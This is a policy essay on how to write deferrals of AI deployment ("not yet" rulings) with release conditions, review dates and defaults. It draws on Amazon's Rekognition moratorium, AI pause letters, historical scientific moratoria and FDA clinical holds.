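# How to defer AI deployment decisions so that they still get decided

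## What a "not yet" ruling is and how it turns into indecision

Governments and companies that control access to an AI system have to decide who may use it and for what. Often they rule that a use may not go ahead now, but that they may permit it later. Such a deferral, or "not yet" ruling, is sensible when the evidence is thin or a safeguard is unfinished, but someone still has to come back and make the final decision.

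### Amazon's one-year moratorium

Amazon sells Rekognition, software that estimates how likely it is that faces in different images belong to the same person. In June 2020 the company announced a one-year moratorium on police use of the software. A moratorium suspends a whole class of activity, and whoever declares it presents it as temporary. *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reports that protests over the killing of George Floyd during an arrest in Minnesota were then at their height, and that civil liberties advocates had long warned that false matches could lead to unjust arrests. In a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon exempted organisations that rescue trafficking victims and look for missing children. It also hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement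 appropriate rules".

Congress passed no rules on police use of facial recognition. Amazon's one-year moratorium was due to end on 10 June 2021, according to the ACLU (2021), a civil liberties organisation that had campaigned on the issue for more than two years before the moratorium. In May 2021 Amazon extended it "until further notice". WHDH's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* noted that the company gave neither a new length nor a reason, and Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* judged that federal rules did not appear close.

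Amazon announced the moratorium for one year, but almost six years later it was still in the service terms of AWS, its cloud computing arm, dated 11 May 2026. The two sentences that set it out give no end date and no condition for lifting it. It covers only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and searches for missing persons remain exempt.

The event Amazon was waiting for has not happened either. In November 2024 Biometric Update's *US election rolls over unresolved biometrics oversight debates* quoted the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, as saying that no federal law specifically governed police use of face recognition. The Service's own *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reported that Congress was still debating the subject in May 2026, while some states and localities had passed limits of their own. In September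 2026 five Democratic lawmakers reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using the technology, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

People now disagree about what the moratorium covers. In January 2024 FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, asked Amazon about an FBI project that used Rekognition. A spokesperson replied that it was false to suggest the company had relaxed the moratorium, and that nothing in the Justice Department's disclosure showed the FBI violating it. Computer Weekly asked directly whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies like the FBI and received the same statement. In Britain a former employee, Charles Forrest, has sued Amazon, alleging that it sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement. Amazon maintains that it kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping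 its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Critics cited in Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* say Amazon never fully disabled the capability.

None of this proves a breach, but Amazon wrote of "police use" in general in 2020, while the 2026 terms refer to "police departments" and a single feature. A scheduled review would have been the natural time to say whether the FBI counts as police.

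### What separates a deferral from its neighbours

A deferral keeps a system out of use for now but, unlike a ban, leaves a way for it to be permitted later. Anyone who wants to reverse a ban has to reopen the original argument and win it.

A conditional permission lets the use begin at once, subject to duties. The AWS terms contain one directly above the moratorium. When law enforcement agencies use face comparison in criminal investigations, an appropriately trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone takes action that could affect civil liberties. The agencies must also publicly disclose how they use face recognition and, except in emergencies, may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without an independent review such as a court order. The two clauses fit together awkwardly, because one regulates much the same use that the other suspends.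 The duties are probably meant for agencies other than police departments, though AWS does not say so explicitly. Amazon could have made those duties a condition for lifting the moratorium, but the terms do not link the two.

A slow review differs from a deferral in that nobody has ruled yet. The applicant is waiting for a first answer, and someone is, at least in principle, working on the file. A regulator can let a review run so long that it has the effect of a deferral without the reasons or dates a deferral should include, so it helps to check whether anyone has ruled on a stalled application.

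### Seven parts and four endings

A complete deferral has seven parts. Amazon's announcement of June 2020 supplied three of them at most.

| Part | What the ruling should state | Amazon, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | The system, the use and the users | Police use of its face recognition, with exemptions for named rescue organisations |
| Why | The risk or the gap in knowledge that justifies waiting | A need for stronger government regulation |
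| Release conditions | The findings or measures that, once met, end the hold in permission | None; a hope that Congress would act |
| Evidence plan | Who produces the missing evidence, by when and at whose cost | None; an offer to help Congress on request |
| Review date | The date by which a named person or body must decide again | A period of one year, with no duty to review |
| Default at expiry | What takes effect if that date passes without a decision | Unstated; "one-year" suggests that the hold would lapse |
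| Who decides | The person or body with authority to end or extend the hold | Unstated; in practice, Amazon |

The missing release conditions mattered because evidence did arrive. The Congressional Research Service reports that many commercial systems have become more accurate over the past decade. It also cites a 2025 study, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, of some current systems that use older, nonproprietary methods. In certain realistic tests, those systems detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects and about 76% of darker-skinned ones. Detecting a face comes before matching it, so the study does not measure false matches directly, but a gap that large is plainly relevant to whether police should rely on such software. Yet neither finding could count for or against release, because Amazon had named no error rate or test, and the one event it hoped for depended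 on a legislature that had no obligation to the company.

The decision-maker can end a deferral by permitting the deployment if the release conditions are met, or by refusing it if the evidence shows that they cannot be met or that the risk is worse than people thought. The decision-maker can also make a reasoned extension, which is a new decision and should state what was learned during the wait, which condition is still open and when the next review will take place. If the deferral continues without anyone deciding to extend it, it has turned into drift.

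Amazon's May 2021 extension falls between the last two. Someone at the company decided to extend the hold, so it was not yet drifting. But the extension gave no reason and set no end date, so no one would have to decide again. Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon has reconsidered since then, and cannot distinguish drift from a refusal the company prefers not to announce.

### Why drift is likely

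A "not yet" ruling can drift into indecision even when everyone acts in good faith, in large part because the harms of using a system are easier to see than the harms of withholding it. Someone wrongly arrested after a face search can name the software and sue over it, and the ACLU pointed to the false arrests of multiple Black men when it welcomed Amazon's extension. But when police go without the software and a burglary stays unsolved, nobody can show that a search would have solved it. Amazon's exemptions fit this pattern, since the company kept the software available for finding missing children and trafficking victims, where the harm of withholding it would have been easiest to picture.

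A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let *H* be the expected harm of releasing a system now and *D* the expected harm of holding it until the next opportunity to decide. Release is better for society whenever *D* is larger than *H*. But the decision-maker is blamed only for harm that others trace to the decision, which is a share *a* of the release harm and a share *b* of the delay harm. Someone who wants to avoid blame will keep waiting as long as *aH* exceeds *bD*. Suppose that *H* is 10 and *D* is 30, and that people trace 90% of release harm but only 5% of delay harm. The decision-maker then compares 9 with 1.5 and waits, even though waiting does three times the damage. With these shares, which are invented for illustration, delay would have to do more than 18 times the damage of release before someone avoiding blame would choose release.

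Deferred questions also lose senior people's attention, because a deferral tends to come out of a moment of public pressure, and the pressure fades. In June 2020 Amazon wrote that Congress appeared ready to take up face recognition. Eleven months later a law looked less likely, and Amazon dropped the time limit.

A "not yet" ruling can also stall because no one has to revisit it unless the ruling names someone who must. The people who wrote it move on to other work. An approved system has an operator who must answer for it, and a refused applicant can appeal, but an open-ended hold gives neither side much to contest.

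This account applies only when waiting mostly hurts outsiders. A company that holds back its main product loses sales for as long as the hold lasts, so it needs no reminder that the hold exists. The danger is instead that it will end the hold before the evidence is in. This is the situation in the company pauses of 2026, including OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, which *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes.

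Drift keeps a system off the market, which may satisfy opponents of the technology, but it doesn't stop the company from releasing the system later. The ACLU welcomed Amazon's extension, but also asked governments to end police use of face recognition entirely, whichever company sells it. It had good reason to want more than the extension, since Amazon set the moratorium itself and can end it without anyone else's agreement. If it did, nobody could object that the test for lifting the moratorium was still unmet, because Amazon never published one.

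### A period without a test, and a test without a date

Two public appeals about advanced AI show what a deferral looks like when it has a period but no test, or the reverse. Both concern the development of AI systems, a step before deployment, and neither had legal force.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to work on shared safety protocols, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. The letter set no test for ending the pause. It did not say whether training could resume after six months if the protocols were unfinished, or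 who would judge whether they were good enough. Because six months was only a minimum, there was also no date by which anyone had to decide whether to end the pause.

The leading laboratories kept training, so the letter's lack of release conditions never caused trouble in practice, but it does affect how people argue about the letter now. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group on internet policy, observes that AI has since grown in use and capability, "yet humans are still around", and counts this against the people who sounded the alarm. A defender could reply that the letter gave no date for a disaster. Without release conditions, neither side can point to a finding that would have shown the pause to be unnecessary.

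The group's main objection is about enforcement. A worldwide pause needs every government and every firm in the industry to comply, but each gains by defecting, and the states that comply have no way to compel a large state that refuses. Better drafting does not solve this problem, because it helps only when the parties have already agreed to stop or some authority can make them.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, sets conditions but no date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Despite the word "prohibition", this is a deferral, because it gives conditions for lifting the ban. But the statement doesn't say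 who would determine whether a consensus exists or how much support counts as strong. Without a date, nobody is obliged to check whether the conditions are close to being met or whether research towards them has stalled.

A review date need not weaken a prohibition, because the ruling can provide that the hold continues if the reviewers reach no decision. The reviewers would then have to state publicly which condition was unmet. A signatory might still defend leaving out a date on the grounds that it creates pressure to lift the prohibition when it arrives, and that a hold that lasts too long may be the smaller mistake where the feared harm is irreversible. That is a fair argument against an expiry date, but it has much less force against a review date.

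AI companies have tried to write such conditions before they have built the system. A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules on what safeguards its models need and when it will hold a model back. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready and the company holds it back, the company has deferred deployment with a release condition it wrote in advance.

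## What became of past moratoria

Scientists, legislatures and treaty bodies have often suspended activities they thought dangerous and promised to review them later. Six well-known moratoria cover most of the ways a stop can end or fail to end. In three cases (recombinant DNA, European approvals of genetically modified crops, and US research on dangerous viruses), the activity resumed under new rules, although the US government has since ordered a second stop on the virus research. The other three, on commercial whaling, new nuclear plants in California and heritable genome editing, have each lasted a decade or more without a decision to lift them.

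### Recombinant DNA: a stop with a meeting attached

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy the result. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss its dangers. Their open letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

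The letter called for a halt to only some of the work, which Time's *Doomsday* describes as experiments involving animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked others to hold off "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and some of the open questions had been settled. They also wanted an international meeting early the following year, which gave the halt something close to a review date.

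Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine. About 150 scientists and a number of lawyers met on schedule in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk, but that a few of the most dangerous should still wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this scheme into formal guidelines. The broad moratorium had lasted about seven months, and the permanent rules took about two years. NIH did not publish a draft policy to replace those rules until August 2026 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

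The release condition was easy to meet because it required only "attempts" at evaluation and "some" resolution. The people who judged whether it had been met also wanted to resume the research. Two of the letter's signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had pioneered the technique. The organisers at Asilomar kept mostly to laboratory safety, leaving aside deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes, both of which later became the subjects of separate moratoria.

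### Genetically modified crops: a stop that nobody declared

From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for its market, though it never formally decided to stop. In June 1999 five member governments declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling genetically modified products and tracing them through the food chain. Applications stayed in the queue. In the terms set out earlier, this was a slow review that had the effect of a deferral.

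The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's moratorium on GMOs in 2003. The WTO's panel found that a general moratorium had been in effect between June 1999 and August 2003, according to the WTO (2006). August 2003 is when the WTO set up the panel, so it does not mark the end of the moratorium. Reuters' *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed* (2006) counts six years from 1998. The European Commission maintained that there had never been a ban on safe products. According to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006), it pointed to more than 30 approved foods and feeds, some approved as late as January 2006. The latest of those approvals came after the moratorium had ended, so they are weak evidence that it never existed.

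The panel called the moratorium general because it covered every pending application, and *de facto* because nobody had formally adopted it. InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties and rulings, summarises it as a procedural decision to delay. The EU had therefore broken a procedural rule, the duty to complete approvals without "undue delay" under the WTO's agreement on food, animal and plant health. The panel found such delay for 24 of the 27 products at issue, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary from the US trade representative's office. It rejected claims against the general moratorium about risk assessment and scientific evidence. Individual countries that had banned products already approved at EU level lost on those claims, because their bans were substantive decisions and lacked enough scientific support, according to IISD,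 a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

The panel objected that applicants had waited years for an answer. It did not rule that the crops were safe or that the EU had to accept them.

The ruling did not end the moratorium either. New labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and the Commission approved a sweet maize called Bt-11 the next month. IISD notes that the panel, which reported two years later, therefore made no recommendation on the general moratorium. The complaint may have made the EU act sooner, but the five governments had also got the rules they had asked for. Lieberman and Zito observe in *Contested frames* that the panel imposed no sanctions and that genetically modified foods were still not readily available in EU countries four years after the ruling.

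### Gain-of-function research: three pauses in thirteen years

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. It is disputed when it makes a virus or other pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, because such work may help scientists prepare for a pandemic but could also start one. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the dispute to experiments that made a lethal bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, the scientists responsible and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such work for 60 days. A year later, they declared the pause over.

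The U.S. Government (2014) imposed the second pause after several accidents at federal laboratories. On 17 October 2014, it stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause was to last until a deliberative process had led to a new policy. In its announcement, the government named the advisory board that would draft recommendations, allowed six months for deliberation and three for writing the policy, and aimed to finish in under a year.

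The funding pause for gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. The advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, after two international symposia and a contractor's risk-benefit study. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review procedure that December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) appeared the same day. The process was late, but someone was responsible for every step, and the last step ended the pause.

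During the pause, the head of a funding agency could let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Of the 21 projects affected, 10 received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, which cites the NIH director's account to *The New York Times*. The exceptions may have prevented real harm, but they also left about half of the affected researchers with little reason to press for a decision.

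Even this moratorium was not fully resolved. Epstein points out that only HHS wrote a review procedure, so the 2014 pause remained in force by default everywhere else in the government. That probably had little effect, since HHS had funded the disputed work. In seven years, HHS reviewed only four proposals under the new procedure. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogens the procedure covered. Either they misunderstood the definition or most of the work was not being reviewed. In CIDRAP's 2017 article *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins said he would have liked to see the framework working before the moratorium ended.

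People still argue about what the 2014 pause covered. NIH decided that a grant involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside it, on condition that work stop if any modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the unmodified strain. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) counts the grant as gain-of-function research that the pause failed to cover. Epstein attributes much of the disagreement to the phrase "gain-of-function" itself, which people use in both a broad and a narrow sense.

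The third pause began on 5 May 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research "at least until" the White House science office had completed a new policy, and it gave that office 120 days to do so. The order did not provide for a missed deadline, but the words "at least until" meant that the suspension would continue if the office missed it.

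The deadline, 2 September 2025, passed without a policy. By then NIH had suspended funding for 40 projects. Britschgi reports that even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list, which included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi and almost nothing on viruses. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials were arguing over how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. Britschgi suggests that the White House office responsible may also have neglected the policy because it was writing the administration's AI policy at the same time.

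The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of a listed dangerous outcome. Research that merely could produce one may be funded after an independent body reviews it. On paper, the deferral thus ended in refusal for some of the suspended projects and possible permission for others. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broad definitions would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

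But the policy did not lift the suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the suspension will end as soon as agencies have issued guidance on applying the policy and set up the review body. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) described the flagged projects as still suspended in August. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body, until 18 October. Because of a drafting slip, it gives 120 days for the guidance in one section and 180 in another, so it is unclear whether the guidance needed to end the suspension was due on 17 November 2026 or is due on 16 January 2027.

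All three pauses overran. Sixty days became a year, "less than one year" became 38 months, and the policy due in 120 days took 441. All three were in one field and partly the work of the same institutions, so other pauses may not overrun by the same ratio, but a decision-maker who promises a four-month pause should at least plan for it to run longer.

### Three stops that go on

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted to reduce commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Under the text, which the California Coastal Commission (2010) reproduces, the IWC was to make a "comprehensive assessment" of the decision's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits by 1990 at the latest. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, the decision was made because the science was too uncertain for members to agree on safe catches,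 and because they differed over whether whaling was acceptable at all.

The scientists largely solved the first problem. In 1992 the Commission accepted a draft specification for a new method of calculating catch limits, as IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) recounts. But the moratorium stayed in place because, according to the annual report of the IWC (1999), the Commission had endorsed the method but would not consider limits above zero until it had also settled other matters, including a system of inspectors and observers. Although the 1982 text had no such condition, there was a good argument for adding one. By then it had emerged that Soviet whalers had falsified their catch records for decades, and a careful formula is useless with false data. Negotiations over inspection reached an impasse in 2006.

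The voting rule makes this outcome hard to change. The moratorium needed three quarters of the votes cast and passed with one vote to spare, by 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions. Lifting it also takes three quarters, so a bloc with slightly more than a quarter of the votes cast can keep the limits at zero indefinitely, whatever the scientists report.

California's moratorium on new nuclear plants has a clear condition for lifting it but no end date. A 1976 law bars the state's Energy Commission from approving a new plant until the Commission finds that a technology for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste has been demonstrated and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. In 1978 the Commission concluded that it could not make this finding. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that the state had an economic reason to avoid plants whose waste could not be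 permanently disposed of. Congress promised that the federal government would start taking the waste by 1998, but the government missed that date and in 2010 abandoned work on its chosen site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

A company that wants to build a reactor in California cannot get closer to a permit by improving its design. Only the federal government can satisfy the state's condition, and it is not the one seeking a permit. Amazon's hope that Congress would regulate face recognition had the same weakness, and Amazon, unlike California, did not specify what would satisfy its condition.

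Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a rider to the yearly budget law that forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money on reviewing trials that would create or modify embryos in this way. The FDA must treat any such application as not received, so the applicant gets neither a refusal it could respond to nor a list of defects to fix. The rider expires with the funding law, so Congress has to renew it every year. This is formally the strictest review schedule of the six cases, but the renewal is one line in a very large bill. Members did consider it in 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, but the full committee restored it within weeks. The rider sets no condition for ending the ban, so neither side knows what evidence would justify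 dropping it.

Scientists have called for moratoria of a fixed length. After a Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, eighteen scientists and ethicists proposed a worldwide pause and suggested that it last five years. In May 2025, when that period would already have ended, three organisations in the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium. Neither call was binding.

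| Case | Dates | Release condition | Review date | Default if nobody decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974–76 | Hazards evaluated, some questions settled | International meeting in early 1975 | Unstated; voluntary | Graded safety rules |
| Commercial whaling | Voted 1982, in effect from 1985/86 | None precise; better science, later also inspection | 1990 at the latest | Zero catch continues | Still in force |
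| EU crop approvals | 1998–2004 | Labelling and tracing rules, according to five governments | None | Applications stay pending | Approvals resumed; WTO found undue delay |
| California nuclear plants | From 1976 | Approved, demonstrated means of waste disposal | None | Bar continues | Condition never met |
| Gain-of-function, second pause | 2014–17 | New federal policy | Goal of under one year | Pause continues | Case-by-case review at HHS |
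| Gain-of-function, third pause | From May 2025 | New policy; later also guidance and a review body | 120 days for the policy | Suspension continues | Policy in July 2026: part banned, part reviewable |
| Heritable genome editing (US rider) | From December 2015 | None | Yearly, with the budget | Rider lapses | Renewed each year |

### What separates the resolved stops from the others

Setting a date was not enough to ensure a decision. The whaling moratorium and the 2025 order each had a date, and the genome editing rider gets a new one every year. Asilomar is the only case in which the review happened on schedule and settled most of the question, and its date was for a specific meeting with named organisers.

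A better predictor is whether someone who could meet the release condition also wanted the moratorium to end. Berg's group wanted to get back to work and could convene the meeting itself. In 2014 the federal government could meet its own condition by finishing its policy, and NIH had researchers waiting for money. The five European governments wanted labelling rules that the EU had the power to pass, and foreign exporters were pressing for the moratorium to end. In California the applicants want the bar lifted but can do nothing about waste disposal. In the whaling case, many of the members who could unblock the inspection scheme do not want whaling to resume.

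The moratoria that were resolved also ended in partial or conditional approval. Graded containment let recombinant DNA researchers start with the safer experiments. HHS could fund part of a virus project and decline the rest, and the EU could approve a crop and require a label on it. The whaling commission also had an intermediate option, because its new method would have allowed limited hunting of some stocks, but a more careful quota does not address the objections of members who oppose killing whales at all.

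Perhaps some disputes were resolved because they were mostly about safety, on which the parties could eventually agree, while the disputes over whaling and heritable editing are about whether anyone should do these things at all. People who already agree on the aim can easily write an achievable condition for lifting a moratorium. If so, good drafting is partly a result of agreement, and better wording in 1982 would not have produced a whaling quota by 1990. With better wording, the International Whaling Commission might still have had to admit that it was refusing to set one. That would have been more honest to the whaling countries and would have spared the Commission's scientists from working on a condition that would not decide the matter.

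These six cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. Long stops are overrepresented in the literature because people have more years to write about them, while there is little reason to remember a hold that expired on schedule, as a local building moratorium may do. A proper count would start from a list of all the stops announced in some period, and would include unresolved cases such as the missed deadline for rules on deep-sea mining. The six cases can show that a given failure happens and how it happens, but not how often, and with so few of them almost any two features will seem to go together.

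### The case for the whaling moratorium as a success

Many supporters of the whaling moratorium wanted whaling to stop, and for the most part it did, so the moratorium can be called a failure only if its purpose was to reach a decision. Norway still hunts whales under a formal objection, Iceland rejoined the International Whaling Commission with a reservation, and Japan left in 2019 to hunt in its own waters, but the large international industry of the twentieth century is gone. Several whale populations have grown strongly, and in 2016 the United States took nine of fourteen humpback populations off its endangered list.

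The moratorium was not responsible for all of that recovery. Humpbacks had been off limits to commercial whalers since the 1960s, and according to the IWC, the argument over catch limits before the moratorium concerned species that were not yet protected. The moratorium extended protection to those species when the existing rules were, in the words of the IWC resolution, "deficient in several important respects". Whales breed slowly, so a mistaken quota can take decades to repair, while the harm from waiting fell on a shrinking industry. In the notation used earlier, *H* was large and *D* was small. A body that weighed both harms fairly might have chosen to keep the limits at zero, and the default kept them there without another vote.

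The objection is that the moratorium's supporters were not candid about wanting a permanent ban. The text promised the whaling countries an assessment and a review of the catch limits. They got the assessment, but the review never led to a quota for them. When Japan withdrew, it complained that the Commission no longer took seriously its founding task of managing whaling as well as conserving whales. Governments asked to accept a temporary stop on something else can cite this history as a reason to refuse, and counts of whales do not measure that harm. Supporters could have avoided it by openly proposing a permanent ban, but they had only one vote to spare in 1982 and might well have lost.

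## How drug regulators hold and release a product

In drug regulation, the company that wants a hold lifted can usually meet the conditions for lifting it itself. The FDA can defer a drug at two points. While the company is planning or running trials, the agency can order a clinical hold, which keeps a trial from starting or continuing until the company fixes the defects the agency lists. When the company later applies to sell the drug, the agency can send a complete response letter explaining why it will not approve the application in its present form. The FDA has used both tools often enough for researchers to make a useful count of how its deferrals end, whereas six famous moratoria are too few for that.

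### The clinical hold

A company that wants to test a new drug on people (the sponsor) first files an investigational new drug application, or IND. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, the sponsor may start its trial 30 days after the FDA receives the IND, unless the agency orders a hold. If FDA staff do nothing in that time, the trial can go ahead.

The FDA may hold a trial only for certain reasons. It may hold a Phase 1 trial if the participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the investigator brochure is misleading or incomplete, or if the IND contains too little information to assess the risks. It may also hold a trial for a life-threatening disease if the trial excludes men or women because the drug might affect their fertility or their future children. It may hold the larger Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials for any of these reasons,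 or if the plan is clearly too poorly designed to meet its objectives.

Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, FDA staff must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. The head of the responsible review division makes the decision. The first notice can be a telephone call, but a written explanation must follow within 30 days. The agency's staff manual, *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), requires this explanation to give the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor must take. Reviewers must label any other criticisms as "nonhold" issues or send them separately, so that the sponsor can tell which problems are blocking the trial. Under the manual, reviewers also should not raise defects that would matter only in an application to sell the drug. If only part of the research is a problem, the division can impose a partial hold and let the rest continue.

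The sponsor answers the hold with what the FDA calls a complete response, which addresses every listed defect, whether or not it resolves them all. If something is missing, FDA staff should notify the sponsor within 14 days. Once the response is complete, staff have 30 days to lift, change or keep the hold, and must explain the decision in writing. Congress wrote the duty to answer into law in 1997, according to the FDA, and the agency now tracks its responses to clinical holds on a public dashboard.

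One weakness of this deadline is that the 30 days start only when FDA staff agree that the sponsor's response is complete. They may also find new defects in the response and continue the hold because of them. A sponsor who disagrees can ask the agency to reconsider and suggest that it consult outside experts, but the agency doesn't have to do either.

The default also changes once a hold is in place. When the FDA misses its 30-day deadline, a trial under a new IND may start, but a trial on hold stays stopped even if the sponsor has submitted a complete response. That makes sense because by then someone has already identified a danger or a serious gap. The manual requires staff who miss the deadline to tell the sponsor how far the review has got and to record the reason.

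The FDA can close the file if a sponsor gives up. When all the trials under an IND have been on hold for a year, the agency may make the IND inactive after giving the sponsor 30 days to object. A sponsor can still return with a new plan, which restarts the original 30-day review period. After five years of inactivity, the agency may propose to terminate the IND, which ends if the sponsor does not reply within 30 days. These steps are optional for the FDA, so a neglected hold can still go unresolved, although each stage gives somebody a reason to look at it.

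### The complete response letter

A sponsor whose trials go well applies for permission to sell the drug. Under eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the FDA's first review must end in either an approval letter or a complete response letter. The agency used to send two kinds of unfavourable letter, "approvable" and "not approvable". FDA (2004) proposed replacing both with the complete response letter, and FDA (2008) made the change final. An applicant who is turned down now gets a list of defects but no official grade for how close the application came to approval.

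The Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012) requires the letter to describe the specific deficiencies the FDA has found. Where possible, the letter also recommends ways to fix them. However, if the data are plainly inadequate, the FDA may send the letter before inspecting the factory or reviewing the proposed label. This saves work on a hopeless application, but an applicant who fixes every listed deficiency may later get a second letter.

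The applicant can then fix the defects and resubmit, withdraw and remain free to apply again later, or ask for the opportunity for a hearing. If it asks for a hearing, the FDA must either approve the application or formally refuse it and offer a hearing on whether there are grounds for refusal, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). The applicant can therefore force the FDA to decide. The parallel rule for biologics, such as vaccines and antibodies, lists only resubmission and withdrawal in the text that FindLaw reproduces.

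If an applicant does none of these things for a year, the FDA may treat this as a request to withdraw the application, although it will grant "any reasonable request" for more time, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Commenters on the 2004 proposal had complained that it contained no way to ask for an extension. Until the applicant acts, it counts under the rule as having agreed to extend the FDA's review period, so the agency cannot fall behind schedule while it waits.

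### Review goals paid for by the industry

The FDA once reviewed drugs much more slowly. Reviews took a median of 29 months in the late 1980s, and more than 70% of new medicines reached a foreign market before the US, according to BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees and the FDA commits to review times. The arrangement lasts five years at a time.

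For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA currently aims to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6 months, counted from the end of a 60-day filing period. It also promises to act on 90% of Class 1 resubmissions, which involve minor matters such as labelling, within 2 months. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, lists a 6-month goal for Class 2 resubmissions, which cover everything more substantial. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the FDA may add 3 months if an applicant submits a major new study during the review.

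To "act" means to approve the drug or send a complete response letter, so a well-reasoned deferral meets the goal just as an approval does. If the regulator misses the goal, the drug stays off the market.

| Who has to act | Time allowed | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, on a new IND | 30 days | The trial may start |
| FDA, on a complete response to a clinical hold | 30 days | The hold continues |
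| Sponsor with all its trials on hold | 1 year | The FDA may make the IND inactive |
| Sponsor with an inactive IND | 5 years | The FDA may propose to terminate it |
| FDA, on an application to sell a drug with a new active ingredient | 10 months, or 6 for priority review, after the 60-day filing period | The application stays pending |
| Applicant with a complete response letter | 1 year, with extensions | The FDA may treat the application as withdrawn |
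| FDA, on a resubmission | 2 or 6 months | The application stays pending |

Reviewing drugs this quickly is expensive. The FDA collected $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees in fiscal year 2025, and the fees and its ordinary budget together supported 5,153 full-time posts for drug review, according to the FDA financial report. The agency met or exceeded 8 of its 10 main review goals that year, according to the FDA performance report. Staffing may become a problem. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. The FDA's authority to collect the fees lapses on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it. The proposed next fee agreement would keep the main review times, according to the HMP Global Learning Network.

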